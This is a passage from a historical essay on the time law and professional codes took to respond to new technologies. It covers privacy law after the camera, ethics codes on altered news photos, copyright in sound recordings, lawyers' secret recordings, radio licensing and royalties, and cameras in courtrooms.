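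Parker had suggested in his opinion that the legislature could forbid advertisers to use a person's name or picture without consent. He wrote that such a rule would not damage the rest of the law because it would apply only to the cases it named. The decision was so unpopular that one of the majority judges published a defence of it in a law journal. At its next session, in 1903, the New York legislature did almost exactly what Parker had proposed. The new statute made it a crime to use a living person's name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent, and allowed the person to sue. NYPPL's *Right to privacy* (2023) repeats a description of the statute as "the earliest of its kind in the nation".

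The Supreme Court of Georgia reached a similar result without a statute in *Pavesich v. New England Life Insurance Co.* (1905). An insurance company had printed a photograph of Paolo Pavesich, an Atlanta artist, beside one of a shabby, sickly man, and invented a statement in which Pavesich praised its policies. The judges unanimously recognised a right of privacy and rejected the reasoning in *Roberson*. Other states gradually followed Georgia. New York had its statute 15 years after the first Kodak and three years after the Brownie. Most of that delay came before anyone had brought a suitable case to the state's highest court, and the legislature acted less than a year after the judges refused to recognise the right.

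New York acted quickly partly because its 1903 statute addressed a much narrower problem than the one Brandeis and Warren had raised. They had complained about newspapers, but the statute dealt with advertising and trade, and the courts held that it did not cover ordinary news pictures.

Other countries took very different amounts of time to respond to similar cameras. In 1867 a Paris court allowed the novelist Alexandre Dumas to stop the sale of photographs of himself with his mistress, even though he had sold the rights to them. According to Jones, the judges held that a person could withdraw consent to protect his dignity. English judges relied on contract and confidence until 2004, when the House of Lords extended the law of confidence to cover the "misuse of private information" in a case about newspaper photographs of the model Naomi Campbell. France protected the sitter 21 years before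 the Kodak, and England did so 116 years after it. Jones uses contrasts like these to argue that technology does not drive law, and the evidence here supports her. All three countries faced the same dispute over the camera, but how long each took to respond depended much more on what its judges already thought the law was for than on the technology.

### Altered news pictures

Photographers were staging news pictures before newspapers could print photographs. At Gettysburg in 1863, Alexander Gardner's team apparently dragged a dead Confederate soldier forty yards, placed a rifle near him and turned his head towards the camera, so that he looked like a fallen sharpshooter. Readers of the illustrated papers had little reason to expect an exact record, because engravers had to redraw each photograph by hand before it could be printed. The halftone process removed that step by breaking a photograph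 into dots that a press could print alongside type. Daily newspapers were using it regularly by the late 1890s.

Halftones printed poorly on cheap paper, so newspaper artists routinely sharpened outlines, painted out backgrounds and removed people who were in the way. Some papers went much further. In 1925 the New York Evening Graphic wanted a picture from the Rhinelander trial, in which a husband claimed that his wife had hidden her race. Her lawyers had her partly undress before the jury, but no photographer was in the room, so the paper posed an actress and pasted in the faces of the people involved. Readers liked the result, and the Graphic published many more of these "composographs".

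The American Society of Newspaper Editors adopted its Canons of Journalism in 1923. The canons required truthfulness and accuracy but contained nothing specific about altering pictures. Press photographers founded the National Press Photographers Association (NPPA) in 1946, mainly to win better access to events and more respect for a trade with a rough reputation. Its early code of ethics required members to strive for pictures that report "truthfully, honestly and objectively". If the code dates from the association's founding, press photographers took about half a century from the spread of the halftone to write down a national standard. Concern for their own standing seems to have prompted them more than any particular fake.

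The standard was also fairly loose in practice. John Filo won a Pulitzer Prize for his picture of a young woman kneeling over a student whom National Guardsmen had shot at Kent State University in 1970. A fence post seemed to stick out of the woman's head. Someone airbrushed it out in the early 1970s, and several leading magazines printed the altered version over the next two decades.

Computers made altering photographs faster and the changes harder to detect. For its February 1982 cover, National Geographic used a digital imaging system to move one of the pyramids at Giza closer to another, so that a horizontal photograph would fit the magazine's vertical format. The editor, Wilbur Garrett, defended the change by saying that the photographer could have got the same view by standing somewhere else. Critics replied that the photographer had not stood there, and the magazine later admitted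 its mistake.

Only large publishers could afford such systems at first, but by the end of the decade they were in everyday use. Gastineau (1991) described publishers who used computers daily to store and manipulate photographs, and imagined photographers opening a magazine to find their pictures "altered almost beyond recognition". The NPPA adopted a statement on digital manipulation in 1991, nine years after the pyramids cover and one year after Adobe released Photoshop, which brought the technique to ordinary desktop computers.

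The statement shows that the NPPA considered the question an old one. It acknowledged that electronic technology brought new challenges, but reaffirmed that "accurate representation is the benchmark of our profession" and told photographers to judge electronic changes by the guidelines they already used for fair and accurate reporting. At about the same time, the Associated Press told its staff that the questions might be new but the answers came from old values. In 2004 the NPPA revised its whole code and told members not to manipulate images in any way that could mislead viewers, a rule that the composographs of 1925 would have broken as clearly as any misleading image made in Photoshop.

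But editors did become much stricter. In 2003 the Los Angeles Times dismissed Brian Walski for combining two of his photographs from Iraq to improve the composition, even though both showed the same scene moments apart. In 2006 Reuters found that Adnan Hajj, a freelance photographer, had added smoke to a picture of Beirut after an air strike, and withdrew all 920 of his pictures from sale. A newspaper editor in the 1920s would hardly have objected to either change. The digital rules restated an old principle, but they also ended editors' tolerance for breaking it.

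Digital cameras raised one problem that the old codes had not covered. A film photographer accused of faking a picture could produce the negative, but a finished digital file may show no sign of changes. World Press Photo, which runs the best-known international contest for news pictures, began requiring the original camera files from photographers who reached the later rounds. In 2015 it compared those files with the entries and disqualified about a fifth of the pictures in the second-to-last round.

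## Sound recordings: who owns them and who may record

American photographers got a copyright statute about five years after cheap portraits reached a mass market, while American record companies waited 70 years for theirs. In a separate dispute, record companies resisted songwriters' claim to payment, which Congress granted in 1909. The companies then spent decades asking for a right of their own, which many songwriters and music publishers opposed.

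### Paying the songwriter

American copyright had covered musical compositions since 1831, but in practice it protected only printed sheet music. Mechanical instruments could play a tune from a roll of perforated paper. In 1888 a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled that such a roll did not copy the sheet music, because it was not "addressed to the eye" and worked only as part of a machine. English judges agreed in *Boosey v. Whight* (1899, upheld on appeal in 1900).

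An appeal court in Washington, D.C., applied the same reasoning to recorded sound in *Stern v. Rosey* (1901). George Rosenberg, known as Rosey, had made wax cylinders of songs owned by the publisher Stern & Company. The court held that even an expert musician could not read the marks in the wax, and it compared the cylinders to those in a music box, which nobody had treated as infringing. Records became a mass medium that same year, so the first-response lag on paying songwriters was zero.

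The question reached the Supreme Court in a case about player-piano rolls. About 70,000 to 75,000 player pianos were in use in the United States in 1902, and manufacturers made at least a million rolls that year. White-Smith, a Boston publisher, sued the Apollo Company over rolls of two songs, "Little Cotton Dolly" and "Kentucky Babe". At first the record business "knew nothing and cared less about the suit", according to The Talking Machine World's *Decision in Famous Copyright Suit* (1908).

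In *White-Smith Music Publishing Company v. Apollo Company* (1908), Justice Day relied on the wording of the copyright statute. A composer had to deposit two copies with the Librarian of Congress and print a notice on a visible part of every copy, and an infringer forfeited every "sheet". Day concluded that Congress had meant something people could read, and he defined a copy of a composition as "a written or printed record of it in intelligible notation". Some witnesses thought a person with great skill and patience might read a piano roll, but most of the testimony was that even the people who made the rolls could not.

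Day added that a broader definition would have made music boxes infringing, and that Congress had amended the law several times without overruling the earlier decisions. He said that if composers were suffering, Congress should help them. Justice Holmes accepted the result because of the earlier decisions, but he thought anything that mechanically reproduced a composer's arrangement of sounds ought to count as a copy, even if that required a new statute.

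Congress passed the 1909 Copyright Act about a year later. *Pre-1972 Sound Recordings*, a 2011 U.S. Copyright Office report, explains that legislators feared a record company might buy up the rights to popular songs and monopolise them. The fear was reasonable, since the Aeolian Company, a leading maker of player pianos, had already signed exclusive contracts with many publishers. The act therefore combined the songwriter's new right with a compulsory licence. A songwriter could refuse to let anyone record a song, but once one company had permission, any other could record it for two cents a copy. That rate lasted until 1978.

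Congress had given songwriters a right over records without changing the definition of a copy, so the readability test lasted until Congress abandoned it in 1976. *Music tells us of things we have not seen*, an article on the case, notes that the test mattered again in debates about copyright in computer code, which programmers once punched on paper.

### Thirty failed bills

*White-Smith* also damaged the record companies' own claim to copyright. In 1906 the Victor Talking Machine Company had asked Congress to protect recordings. The companies dropped the request after the ruling, apparently because they could hardly argue that a record was an author's writing when they had just benefited from a decision that people could not read a record.

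A member of Congress introduced the first bill to protect recordings in 1925, and more than thirty had failed by 1951. A 1939 proposal would have used communications law instead of copyright. General copyright reform was also hard to pass. In *A Brief History of Copyright Revision* (2026), a panel discussion, Justin Hughes describes a complete revision that passed the House in January 1931. The Senate was debating it when a filibuster on another subject used up the session. Its sponsor, Albert Vestal, reintroduced it and then died, and his successor as committee chairman disliked it. A 1931 act might not have covered recordings, but Congress did not complete a general revision for another 45 years.

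Most of the recording bills failed because too many groups expected to lose money. Radio stations and jukebox makers did not want anyone to charge for playing records. Music publishers and songwriters did not want to share their income with performers and record companies. The American Federation of Musicians, a union, feared that a royalty set by statute would weaken its members' bargaining power. Even the supporters disagreed about whether the company or the performer should own the copyright. A congressional committee quoted by Rosenblatt and Singer reported in 1940 that thought on the subject had not "become crystallized", and the Copyright Office used the same word in 1961.

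Some opponents of copyright for recordings argued that recordings were not creative enough, or that the Constitution allowed Congress to protect only "writings". The constitutional argument was hard to sustain because the Supreme Court had accepted a photograph as a writing in 1884. Judge Learned Hand, whose 1921 ruling had protected everyday snapshots, wrote in 1955 that Congress could protect records too.

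Barbara Ringer, who later ran the Copyright Office, reviewed the failed bills in 1957. She concluded that both sides had argued from economic self-interest and that their arguments centered on radio. She found "practically no direct opposition" to a ban on duplicating records. If she was right, nearly everyone agreed on such a ban at least 14 years before Congress passed one, and the fight over radio play delayed it.

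Record companies could manage without a federal copyright for so long partly because state and local law gave them some protection. State courts often treated copying records as unfair competition, and Los Angeles had an ordinance against it. The 70-year lag therefore applies only to federal law, since copying records was unlawful in parts of the country for much of that time.

### The musicians' strike

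The musicians' union used its bargaining power instead of waiting for a statute. Its members lost work when radio stations and bars replaced live bands with records, and a federal appeals court had ruled in 1940 that a station could play any record it bought. Musicians had no control over a record after its sale, so on 1 August 1942 the union's president, James Petrillo, stopped its members from recording for the commercial companies.

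The companies sold reissues and recordings they had stockpiled before the ban. Singers, who mostly belonged to other unions or none, recorded with choirs instead of bands. Decca settled in September 1943, but Columbia and RCA Victor held out until November 1944. By then Petrillo had defied an order from the National War Labor Board and turned down a personal appeal from President Roosevelt.

The union won a small payment on every record sold, which the record companies paid into a union fund. The fund hired musicians to give free public concerts, so some of the money reached players who never made records. But the union won nothing from the radio stations and jukebox owners whose use of records had started the dispute. In 1947 Congress banned employers from paying into funds that a union alone controlled, and Petrillo called a second strike in 1948. The strike ended that December, when the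 companies agreed to pay an independent trustee instead.

American musicians therefore had a collective income from record sales 27 years before recordings had a federal copyright. This probably made the union warier of a royalty set by statute. But the arrangement was weak because it bound only the companies that signed it, not the people who copied records illegally.

### Pirates and a narrower bill

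Cheap tape made copying records a large business in the late 1960s. In *Prohibiting Piracy of Sound Recordings* (1971), the House Judiciary Committee put pirate sales at more than $100 million a year, against about $300 million for legitimate recorded tapes. Under the compulsory licence of 1909, a pirate who paid the songwriter two cents a copy could duplicate the recording without breaking federal law. Pirates paid nothing to the performers or to the musicians' pension and welfare funds. Other bootleggers sold music that record companies had never released, such as *Great White Wonder*, a collection of Bob Dylan's sessions with the Band.

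At the same time, the record companies were losing confidence in state law. In 1964 the Supreme Court had decided two cases about lamp designs, and its reasoning seemed to prevent states from banning copies of anything that federal patent and copyright law left unprotected. Pirates were now citing these rulings in their defence. Only eight states had passed statutes against record piracy, and elsewhere the companies had to sue for unfair competition.

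The record companies now wanted protection from copying more than payment for radio play, so a compromise was possible. Broadcasters had been the main opponents of a record copyright, according to the Copyright Clearance Center's *Copyright Law*. A 1969 Senate revision bill had included a performance right, which would have entitled the companies to payment for radio play. In February 1971 Senator John McClellan introduced a short bill that covered only reproduction and distribution, which left radio stations little reason to fight it. It became law on 15 October.

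McClellan's bill also moved quickly because Congress separated it from the general revision of copyright, which had stalled over cable television. The House Judiciary Committee regretted the separation but thought piracy was too urgent a problem to put off. Governments were about to meet in Geneva to complete a treaty against record piracy, and the State Department wanted an American law to support its negotiators.

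Some of the companies that copied records asked for a compulsory licence. They argued that since record companies could use any song for two cents, others should be able to copy any recording for a set fee. The committee replied that a recording was a finished product, while a song was only its raw material. It added that a licence would let pirates copy only the hits and leave the original companies with the losses on everything else.

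The new right was narrow. It covered only the actual sounds on a recording, so a rival could still hire musicians to imitate a hit. The committee also did not intend it to stop private taping at home. Congress limited the right to recordings made and copyrighted before 1975 because it hoped the general revision would cover later ones. When the revision was late, Congress removed the cut-off date.

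### Recordings made before 1972

The 1971 act applied only to recordings made on or after 15 February 1972. Congress left older recordings to the states without explaining why, and in 1973 the Supreme Court confirmed that states could protect them. When Congress brought almost all other works under federal law in 1976, it left these recordings out again.

One theory in the U.S. Copyright Office's report is that the exemption for old records was a mistake. The Justice Department had warned that the revision would cancel the states' laws against piracy and expose these records to copying, and the Senate responded by exempting them. According to the copyright treatise *Nimmer on Copyright*, both had overlooked that the revision itself would have protected the records. One odd result was that a song published in 1922 came out of copyright at the end of 1997, but a recording of it made in the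 same year was due to stay protected until 2067.

Digital radio services had owed royalties for playing recordings since 1995, but only for those under federal copyright, which did not cover older recordings. Owners of the older recordings, including two members of the 1960s band the Turtles, sued under state law. The Music Modernization Act of 2018 extended the digital performance right to these recordings. It also gave their owners federal remedies against unauthorized copying and set dates for the recordings to enter the public domain. Those published before 1923 were first, on 1 January 2022.

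Rosenblatt and Singer date the end of the phonograph's lag to 1971 and treat the 2018 act as part of the history of radio. That is reasonable for new recordings, but for the owner of a recording from 1960, the settlement lag was 117 years.

### Britain's ten years

Britain dealt with songwriters and record companies in one statute, the Copyright Act 1911. In 1908 the members of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, had agreed that composers should control mechanical recordings of their music, and Parliament rewrote British copyright law to comply. The Act reversed the result of *Boosey v. Whight* and gave composers a royalty under a compulsory licence. It also protected records themselves for 50 years, much as if they were musical works.

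| Question | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Must a record company pay the songwriter? | 8 years (1909) | 10 years (1911) |
| Does the recording have its own national copyright? | 70 years (1971), or 117 for older recordings (2018) | 10 years (1911) |

These figures use 1901 as the start date for both countries. That date is only approximate for Britain, but a different one could not explain a 60-year gap between two countries that were buying the same machines.

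The British act avoided some of the arguments that later delayed Congress. It treated the owner of the original plate as the author of the record, so nobody had to decide whether the performer or the company had done the creative work. Parliament also had no constitutional clause about "writings" to satisfy. But performers got no share in the new copyright, and Parliament waited until 1925 to make it an offence to record them without their consent.

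The date of the British act may have mattered even more. In 1911 there were no broadcasters to object. Congress could also have acted before broadcasting began, in 1909, but it didn't receive the first bill to protect recordings until 1925, when the country had hundreds of radio stations. The stations had good reason to worry about such a right, as an English court showed in 1934 when it held that the 1911 act also let record companies control the playing of their records in public.

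The Rome Convention of 1961 set minimum international protection for performers, record companies and broadcasters. Rosenblatt and Singer use it to estimate a 60-year lag for many countries outside the United States. The estimate is crude because Britain had already protected records for half a century by 1961, while St Kitts and Nevis ratified the convention only in 2025. The United States has never joined, but the convention gave Congress a reason to act, since American companies stood to collect more royalties abroad if American law offered foreigners something in return.

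### Lawyers who record in secret

Recording machines also raised the question of whether professional ethics allowed lawyers to record people without telling them. The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes ethics opinions that influence but do not bind the state bodies that discipline lawyers. *The Legal Ethics of Secret Client Recordings* (Bliss, 2020) traces the ABA's position to 1936, when it considered a prosecutor who had recorded a defendant talking to his lawyer. The ABA said using the recording as evidence would be improper because a lawyer had a duty of candour. In 1967 it applied the same duty to a lawyer who had secretly recorded a client admitting on the telephone that he owed legal fees.

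The ABA's general ban on secret recording, Formal Opinion 337, is dated 10 August 1974, the day after Richard Nixon left office. Secret tapes had helped to end his presidency, and many of those involved in the Watergate scandal were lawyers. Bliss sees the opinion as a response to Watergate. Watergate probably explains the timing, but the ABA was extending an older rule. The New York State Bar Association had condemned secret recording several months earlier, according to its *Opinion 515*.

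The ABA's ethics committee concluded in 1974 that lawyers should not secretly record people, even where the law allowed it, because doing so was deceitful. It allowed only for a possible exception in law enforcement. Sixteen states adopted the ban over the next 25 years, but half of them widened the exceptions, for instance to let defence lawyers record witnesses. Nine other states chose to judge each case on its facts.

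The committee withdrew the ban in *Electronic Recordings by Lawyers Without the Knowledge of All Participants* (2001), its Formal Opinion 01-422. It was troubled by the number of exceptions, and in 1983 the ABA had dropped its rule against "even the appearance of impropriety". It also argued that secret recording was no longer inherently deceitful, because people could not reasonably assume that nobody was recording them. As evidence, it cited the spread of recording devices, the law in most states, and the habits of police, private investigators and journalists, but no survey of what people expected when they spoke to a lawyer.

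Press photographers' rules had become stricter as altering a picture became easier, whereas the ABA relaxed its rule as recording became easier. The difference makes some sense because readers still expected news pictures to be accurate after Photoshop, while the committee believed that people's expectations about recording had changed.

Lawyers still could not secretly record conversations where state law required everyone's consent, or falsely deny that they were recording. The committee's members disagreed on whether lawyers could secretly record their own clients, though all thought it almost always advisable to tell the client first. State and local bars also remained divided. In *Formal Opinion 2003-02* (2003), the New York City Bar Association allowed undisclosed recording only where disclosure would impair "a generally accepted societal good". By 2020, Bliss counted nine states where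 the law required everyone's consent, seven where ethics opinions treated secret recording as inherently unethical, 21 that generally allowed it and 13 with no stated position.

Philips introduced the compact cassette, a pocket-sized medium for recording speech, in 1963. The ABA adopted a general ban on secret recording by lawyers 11 years later and withdrew it 38 years after the cassette's introduction, although it had issued its first opinion on secret recording 27 years before the cassette. Whether lawyers may secretly record their clients is still unresolved nationally. The New York City Bar Association addressed the question again in December 2025, in an opinion on AI notetaking software. According to the National Law Review, the association interprets a lawyer's duties as requiring the client's consent to a recording, even in states where the law requires only one party's consent.

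## Broadcasting: frequencies, music and cameras in court

American AM and FM stations still pay nothing to performers or record companies for playing their recordings, because the copyright that recordings gained in 1971 did not cover airplay. Other questions about broadcasting were settled much faster. Within seven years of the first scheduled broadcasts, Congress had decided who could use a frequency, and in less than five an appeals court had ruled that broadcasting a song was a public performance of it.

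KDKA in Pittsburgh began those broadcasts in November 1920, and the United States had more than 500 stations by 1923. Rosenblatt and Singer date radio as a mass medium for music from 1924, when AT&T's network of 16 stations could give a musician a national audience. Their date suits the disputes over music, but 1920 is a better starting point for the dispute over frequencies, because stations can interfere with one another without belonging to a network.

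### Dividing the frequencies

Two stations that transmit on the same frequency in the same area interfere with each other. Congress passed the Radio Act of 1912 a few months after the *Titanic* sank, with ships and wireless telegraphs in mind. The act required every transmitter to have a licence from the Secretary of Commerce and Labor, but gave him no grounds for refusing one. Herbert Hoover, who became Secretary of Commerce in 1921, at first put almost all broadcasters on a single wavelength, 360 metres, so stations in the same city had to agree on when each would broadcast.

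Hoover refused a licence to the Intercity Radio Company, a telegraph business in New York, because he could find no wavelength that would keep it from interfering with other stations. In *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co.* (1923), a federal appeals court in Washington held that he had to license any applicant who met the terms of the act. His only discretion was to choose the wavelength that would cause the least interference.

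Hoover managed for three more years with that power and the industry's cooperation. He held four national conferences between 1922 and 1925, where broadcasters and engineers discussed how to share the airwaves. But the number of stations grew too fast. The Supreme Court recounted in *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943) that by November 1925 almost 600 stations filled every channel and another 175 applicants were waiting.

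The Zenith Radio Corporation then challenged what remained of Hoover's authority. Hoover had limited its Chicago station, WJAZ, to two hours a week on a frequency it shared with a Denver station. Zenith moved WJAZ to a frequency that the United States had agreed to leave to Canada, and the government prosecuted. In *United States v. Zenith Radio Corp.* (April 1926), a federal judge in Chicago found nothing in the 1912 act that let Hoover restrict a station's frequency or hours in this way. The acting Attorney General reached much the same conclusion in July, and Hoover stopped trying to control stations' frequencies and hours.

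Almost 200 new stations began broadcasting over the next seven months. Existing stations changed frequency, raised their power and extended their hours as they pleased. The Supreme Court wrote in the 1943 case that "with everybody on the air, nobody could be heard."

The House had passed a radio bill in January 1923, but the Senate did not act on it. In 1926 both chambers passed bills, then adjourned for the summer without agreeing whether the Secretary or an independent commission should issue licences. They compromised quickly after Hoover's system collapsed, and President Coolidge signed the Radio Act on 23 February 1927, ten months after the *Zenith* ruling. The act created a Federal Radio Commission, which could refuse a licence and had to judge applications by the "public convenience, interest, or necessity". It gave licensees no property right in their frequencies.

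Congress acted on radio interference partly because almost nobody gained from waiting. Interference hurt established stations, listeners and the manufacturers who sold them radio sets. Even the new stations that had caused it could not reach an audience through the noise. By contrast, radio stations had an interest in blocking a copyright for records.

Some economists give a different explanation. Ronald Coase argued in "The Federal Communications Commission" (1959) that ordinary property rights could have dealt with interference if Congress had allowed courts to develop them. An Illinois court had started to do so in November 1926, when it ordered a small station to keep away from the frequency that the *Chicago Tribune*'s station, WGN, had used first. The next month Congress required licensees to waive any claim to own a frequency. Congress therefore seems to have worried about private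 ownership as well as interference. Still, the Illinois ruling was one trial judge's order against one station, and radio signals crossed state lines.

In the Communications Act of 1934, Congress replaced the radio commission with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which also took charge of telephones and telegraphs. The Act kept the licensing rules of 1927 with few changes, so the settlement lag on frequencies is the seven years from KDKA's first broadcasts to the 1927 rules. The first response came three years after those broadcasts, if the *Intercity* ruling counts as one, although it made the problem worse.

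Britain avoided the problem because its old statute happened to suit the new medium. Under an act of 1904, nobody could transmit without a licence from the Postmaster General, and he could refuse one, a power that the old American statute did not give Hoover. In 1922 the Postmaster General arranged for the manufacturers to form a single British Broadcasting Company rather than license each of them separately.

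The American licensing system also affected how courts treated later media. Judges accepted rules for broadcasters that they would not have accepted for newspapers, largely because frequencies were scarce. *The Newness of New Technology* (Price, 2001) describes how American judges ask whether each new medium resembles newspapers, broadcasting or cable before deciding how far the government may regulate it.

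### Songs on the air

Songwriters had a strong legal position when radio arrived. In 1897, Congress had given them an exclusive right to perform their music in public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *On the Radio* (2025). No songwriter could monitor every dance hall to enforce this right, so in 1914 a group of them founded the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers (ASCAP), which sold *blanket licences* covering every song in its catalogue for one fee.

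ASCAP asked radio stations to buy the same licence. Many refused, and in 1923 a group of them founded the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), largely to resist the fees. That year a federal judge in New Jersey ruled against a Newark department store whose station had broadcast the song "Mother Machree". The store had argued that it was not performing for profit because listeners paid nothing. The judge disagreed, noting that the station advertised the store on air as one of America's great stores.

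But a judge in Ohio took the opposite view of a similar broadcast, because he thought a performance could be public only if people gathered to hear it. The federal appeals court reversed him in *Jerome H. Remick & Co. v. American Automobile Accessories Co.* (1925), holding that a performance could be public even if the listeners were at home and could not communicate with one another. The judges acknowledged that Congress could not have had radio in mind when it passed the copyright statute in 1909. They said courts should not stretch a statute to cover new situations, but also should not let people evade it because of "changing habits due to new inventions and discoveries".

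The first-response lag is therefore one year counting from 1924, or negative if the New Jersey ruling counts as the first response. The word "perform" was broad enough to cover what the stations did, unlike "copy" in the piano-roll cases.

Later disputes were mostly about the price. When ASCAP demanded much higher fees for 1941, broadcasters no longer argued that radio could use songs for free. They dropped ASCAP's songs for most of that year and played tunes that were out of copyright, along with music from Broadcast Music, Inc., a rival they had set up in 1939.

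### Records on the air

Early stations seldom played records because they had to put a microphone in front of a phonograph horn, which sounded poor. Rosenblatt and Singer add that regulators made stations announce repeatedly that the music was recorded, and favoured applicants who promised not to use recordings. The first regular disc-jockey programme, *Make Believe Ballroom*, began only in 1935, on WNEW in New York.

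The bandleader Paul Whiteman objected to radio programmes that played his old records, because they competed with his live broadcasts. Some of his records carried a label forbidding radio use. At first such labels seemed likely to hold up in court, because in 1937 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court had stopped a Philadelphia station from playing similarly labelled records by another bandleader, Fred Waring.

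Whiteman and his record company, RCA, each claimed the right to stop WNEW, and a trial judge ruled against the station. The federal appeals court in New York reversed that decision in *RCA Manufacturing Co. v. Whiteman* (1940). Judge Learned Hand reasoned that copyright was a power to prevent copying, and the station had copied nothing because it had played records that Whiteman and RCA had made and sold. In his view, any right they had in the performance ended with the sale, and they could not revive it with a notice on the label. Hand knew that the Pennsylvania court disagreed, but he thought that letting musicians control their records indefinitely would defeat the limits Congress had put on copyright.

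As in 1971, Congress granted no performance right for recordings in its general revision of copyright law in 1976. According to the Congressional Research Service, earlier drafts had included one, but legislators dropped it for fear of delaying the whole revision. They asked the Copyright Office for a study instead, and the office recommended a performance right in 1978 and 1991.

Congress finally created a performance right in sound recordings in response to digital radio. The record companies had long accepted that airplay helped to sell records, but they feared that listeners would make perfect copies of digital broadcasts and stop buying records. The Digital Performance Right in Sound Recordings Act of 1995 required satellite, cable and internet radio services to pay for the recordings they played. These services have a compulsory licence, but on-demand services have to negotiate with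 the record companies.

Congress exempted ordinary broadcasts. The Senate Judiciary Committee said in 1995 that airplay had benefited performers considerably, and it did not want to disturb a relationship that suited both industries. It also noted that broadcasters had public-service obligations and seemed to pose no threat to record sales. These arguments were reasonable when listeners bought most of the music they liked, but they are weaker now that many people stream a song after hearing it on the radio.

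The odd result is that a station that plays a record over the air owes the performers nothing, but has to pay if it streams the same programme online. The Librarian of Congress, who then had the final say on royalty rates, confirmed this in 2002. Half of the internet royalty goes to the copyright owner, 45% to the featured artists and 5% to backing musicians and singers.

Rosenblatt and Singer attribute the exemption to where the two industries are located. The four largest radio chains own less than a fifth of the roughly 15,000 American stations, and smaller businesses across the country own the rest. The recorded music industry is concentrated in New York, Tennessee, California and Florida. Almost every member of Congress therefore hears from local broadcasters, but few hear from a local record company. This explains well why the broadcasters keep winning, but not why they lost to the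 songwriters in 1925. The songwriters already had a right and needed only a court to apply it, whereas performers needed a new statute.

The current proposal, the American Music Fairness Act, would extend the performance right to AM and FM broadcasts. It would cap the fees of stations with less than $1.5 million in annual revenue, unless they belonged to a larger business. Broadcasters support a rival resolution declaring that Congress should not impose any such fee. The resolution would have no legal force, but by December 2025 it had 225 cosponsors in the House, more than half the members, while the Act had 11.

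Oxenford (2025), a lawyer who represents broadcasters, described a Senate committee hearing on the bill that month. Little has happened since. NAB head Curtis LeGeyt said in July 2026 that there had been "no movement" in talks with the record industry, according to ArtistDirect's *Broadcasters Push AM Radio in Cars While Fighting New Royalty Bill* (2026). In September, *The American Music Fairness Act* (2026), a post on The Trichordist, a blog that supports the bill, described the bill as still alive. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027.

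The broadcasters have done much better with their own bill, which would require carmakers to put AM radio in every new vehicle. It had about 370 cosponsors in July, and the House passed it in September, as KTRH's *Houses Passes AM Radio For Every Vehicle Act* (2026) reported. Supporters of the royalty have tried to link the two bills, so far without success.

Pressure from abroad may help American performers, since foreign royalties were one reason Congress protected recordings in 1971. Rosenblatt and Singer list Iran, North Korea and Rwanda among the few other countries where performers have no right to payment for radio airplay, and China left the group in 2021. Most European Union countries pay American performers for airplay even though American stations do not pay Europeans. Houghton (2026), in *US Coalition Fights to Save $300M in EU Music Royalties*, reports that the European Commission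 is considering whether to end these payments, which are worth nearly $300 million a year. The Commission opened a consultation in September 2026 that also covers performers' pay, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). Elinski (2026), in *The Radio Loophole's Expiration Date*, argues from history for reform, saying the radio exemption is inconsistent with how Congress has treated other exceptions to copyright.

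Rosenblatt and Singer put radio's settlement lag at 71 years, from 1924 to the 1995 act. They argue that the act now covers much of the audience because listening has moved online. That is uncertain because the surveys they cite differ widely. One found that streaming made up 39% of listening to AM and FM stations, and another found only 13%.

The 1995 act changed nothing for over-the-air broadcasts. Stations have been free to play records without paying the performers since the *Whiteman* decision in 1940. Treating that decision as the answer gives a fairly short lag of 16 years from 1924, although performers have been trying to overturn it ever since. But if the question stays open until Congress either grants performers a right to payment or stops considering one, radio is a censored case with a lag of at least 102 years. The 16-year figure is more useful for judging how soon businesses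 knew where they stood, and the 102-year figure for judging how long an organised industry can hold off a change.

### Advertising and news

The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB) adopted broadcasters' first national code in 1929, with standards on fraud, offensive material and advertising. The code barred members from broadcasting commercial announcements between 7 and 11 p.m., when families listened together. But the NAB had no real means of enforcing this rule, and sponsors wanted the evening audience most, so within a few years advertising filled those hours.

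The NAB's later codes for radio and television did limit the number of advertisements, and the limits lasted until the Justice Department sued. The department argued that the television code, which broadcasters had seen as restraint, worked like a cartel, restricting the supply of advertising to keep its price high. After a judge ruled against part of the code in 1982, the NAB abandoned all its codes.

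Newspapers tried to set the rules for radio news as well. In 1933 the Associated Press and the other main agencies stopped supplying news to the networks, so CBS hired its own reporters. That December, at the Biltmore Hotel in New York, the networks agreed to give up gathering news. In return they would get two five-minute bulletins a day from a bureau that the agencies supplied. The bulletins would be timed not to compete with the morning and evening papers, and the networks could not sell advertising around them.

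The agreement started to fail almost at once because independent stations had not signed it. New agencies sold them news, and in 1935 United Press and the International News Service, which had both backed the boycott, began selling to stations too. Publishers had made a rule quickly, but the people it was meant to restrain had little reason to follow it.

### Cameras in court

The legal profession's rule on cameras in court lasted much longer. In 1925 the Chicago radio station WGN broadcast the trial of John Scopes, a Tennessee teacher accused of teaching evolution. Ten years later, hundreds of reporters and photographers came to the small town of Flemington, New Jersey, where Bruno Hauptmann was on trial for the murder of the aviator Charles Lindbergh's baby son. The judge forbade filming while the court was sitting, but newsreel companies filmed testimony from the balcony and cinemas showed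 it.

In September 1937 the ABA adopted Canon 35 of its rules for judges. Under it, judges should not permit photography or broadcasting in court, on the grounds that both detracted from the "essential dignity" of a trial and misled the public. The Hauptmann trial clearly prompted the canon, though much of what had gone wrong there had little to do with cameras. Crowds had packed the courtroom, and lawyers had argued the case in the newspapers, which was harder to stop than the use of cameras.

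The ABA took 13 years, from 1924 to 1937, to adopt Canon 35. It extended the rule to television in 1952, only about four years after the medium began to spread in the late 1940s. Most states adopted Canon 35. The federal courts had a separate rule, Rule 53, which banned photography and radio broadcasting in criminal cases from 1946.

Texas was one of two states that still let the judge decide whether to allow cameras when Billie Sol Estes, a well-known financier, stood trial there for swindling in 1962. Stations carried a two-day pretrial hearing live. At least 12 cameramen worked in the courtroom, cables ran across the floor, and three microphones stood on the judge's bench. For the trial itself, the judge confined the cameras to a booth at the back and limited live coverage.

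The Supreme Court overturned Estes's conviction by five votes to four in *Estes v. Texas* (1965). Justice Clark wrote that television could distract jurors, affect witnesses and burden the judge, even if nobody could prove it had harmed a particular defendant. But he added that if technology removed these hazards, "we will have another case". Justice Harlan, who cast the deciding vote, agreed only for notorious trials like this one. He thought television might one day become so ordinary that it would no longer disturb a court.

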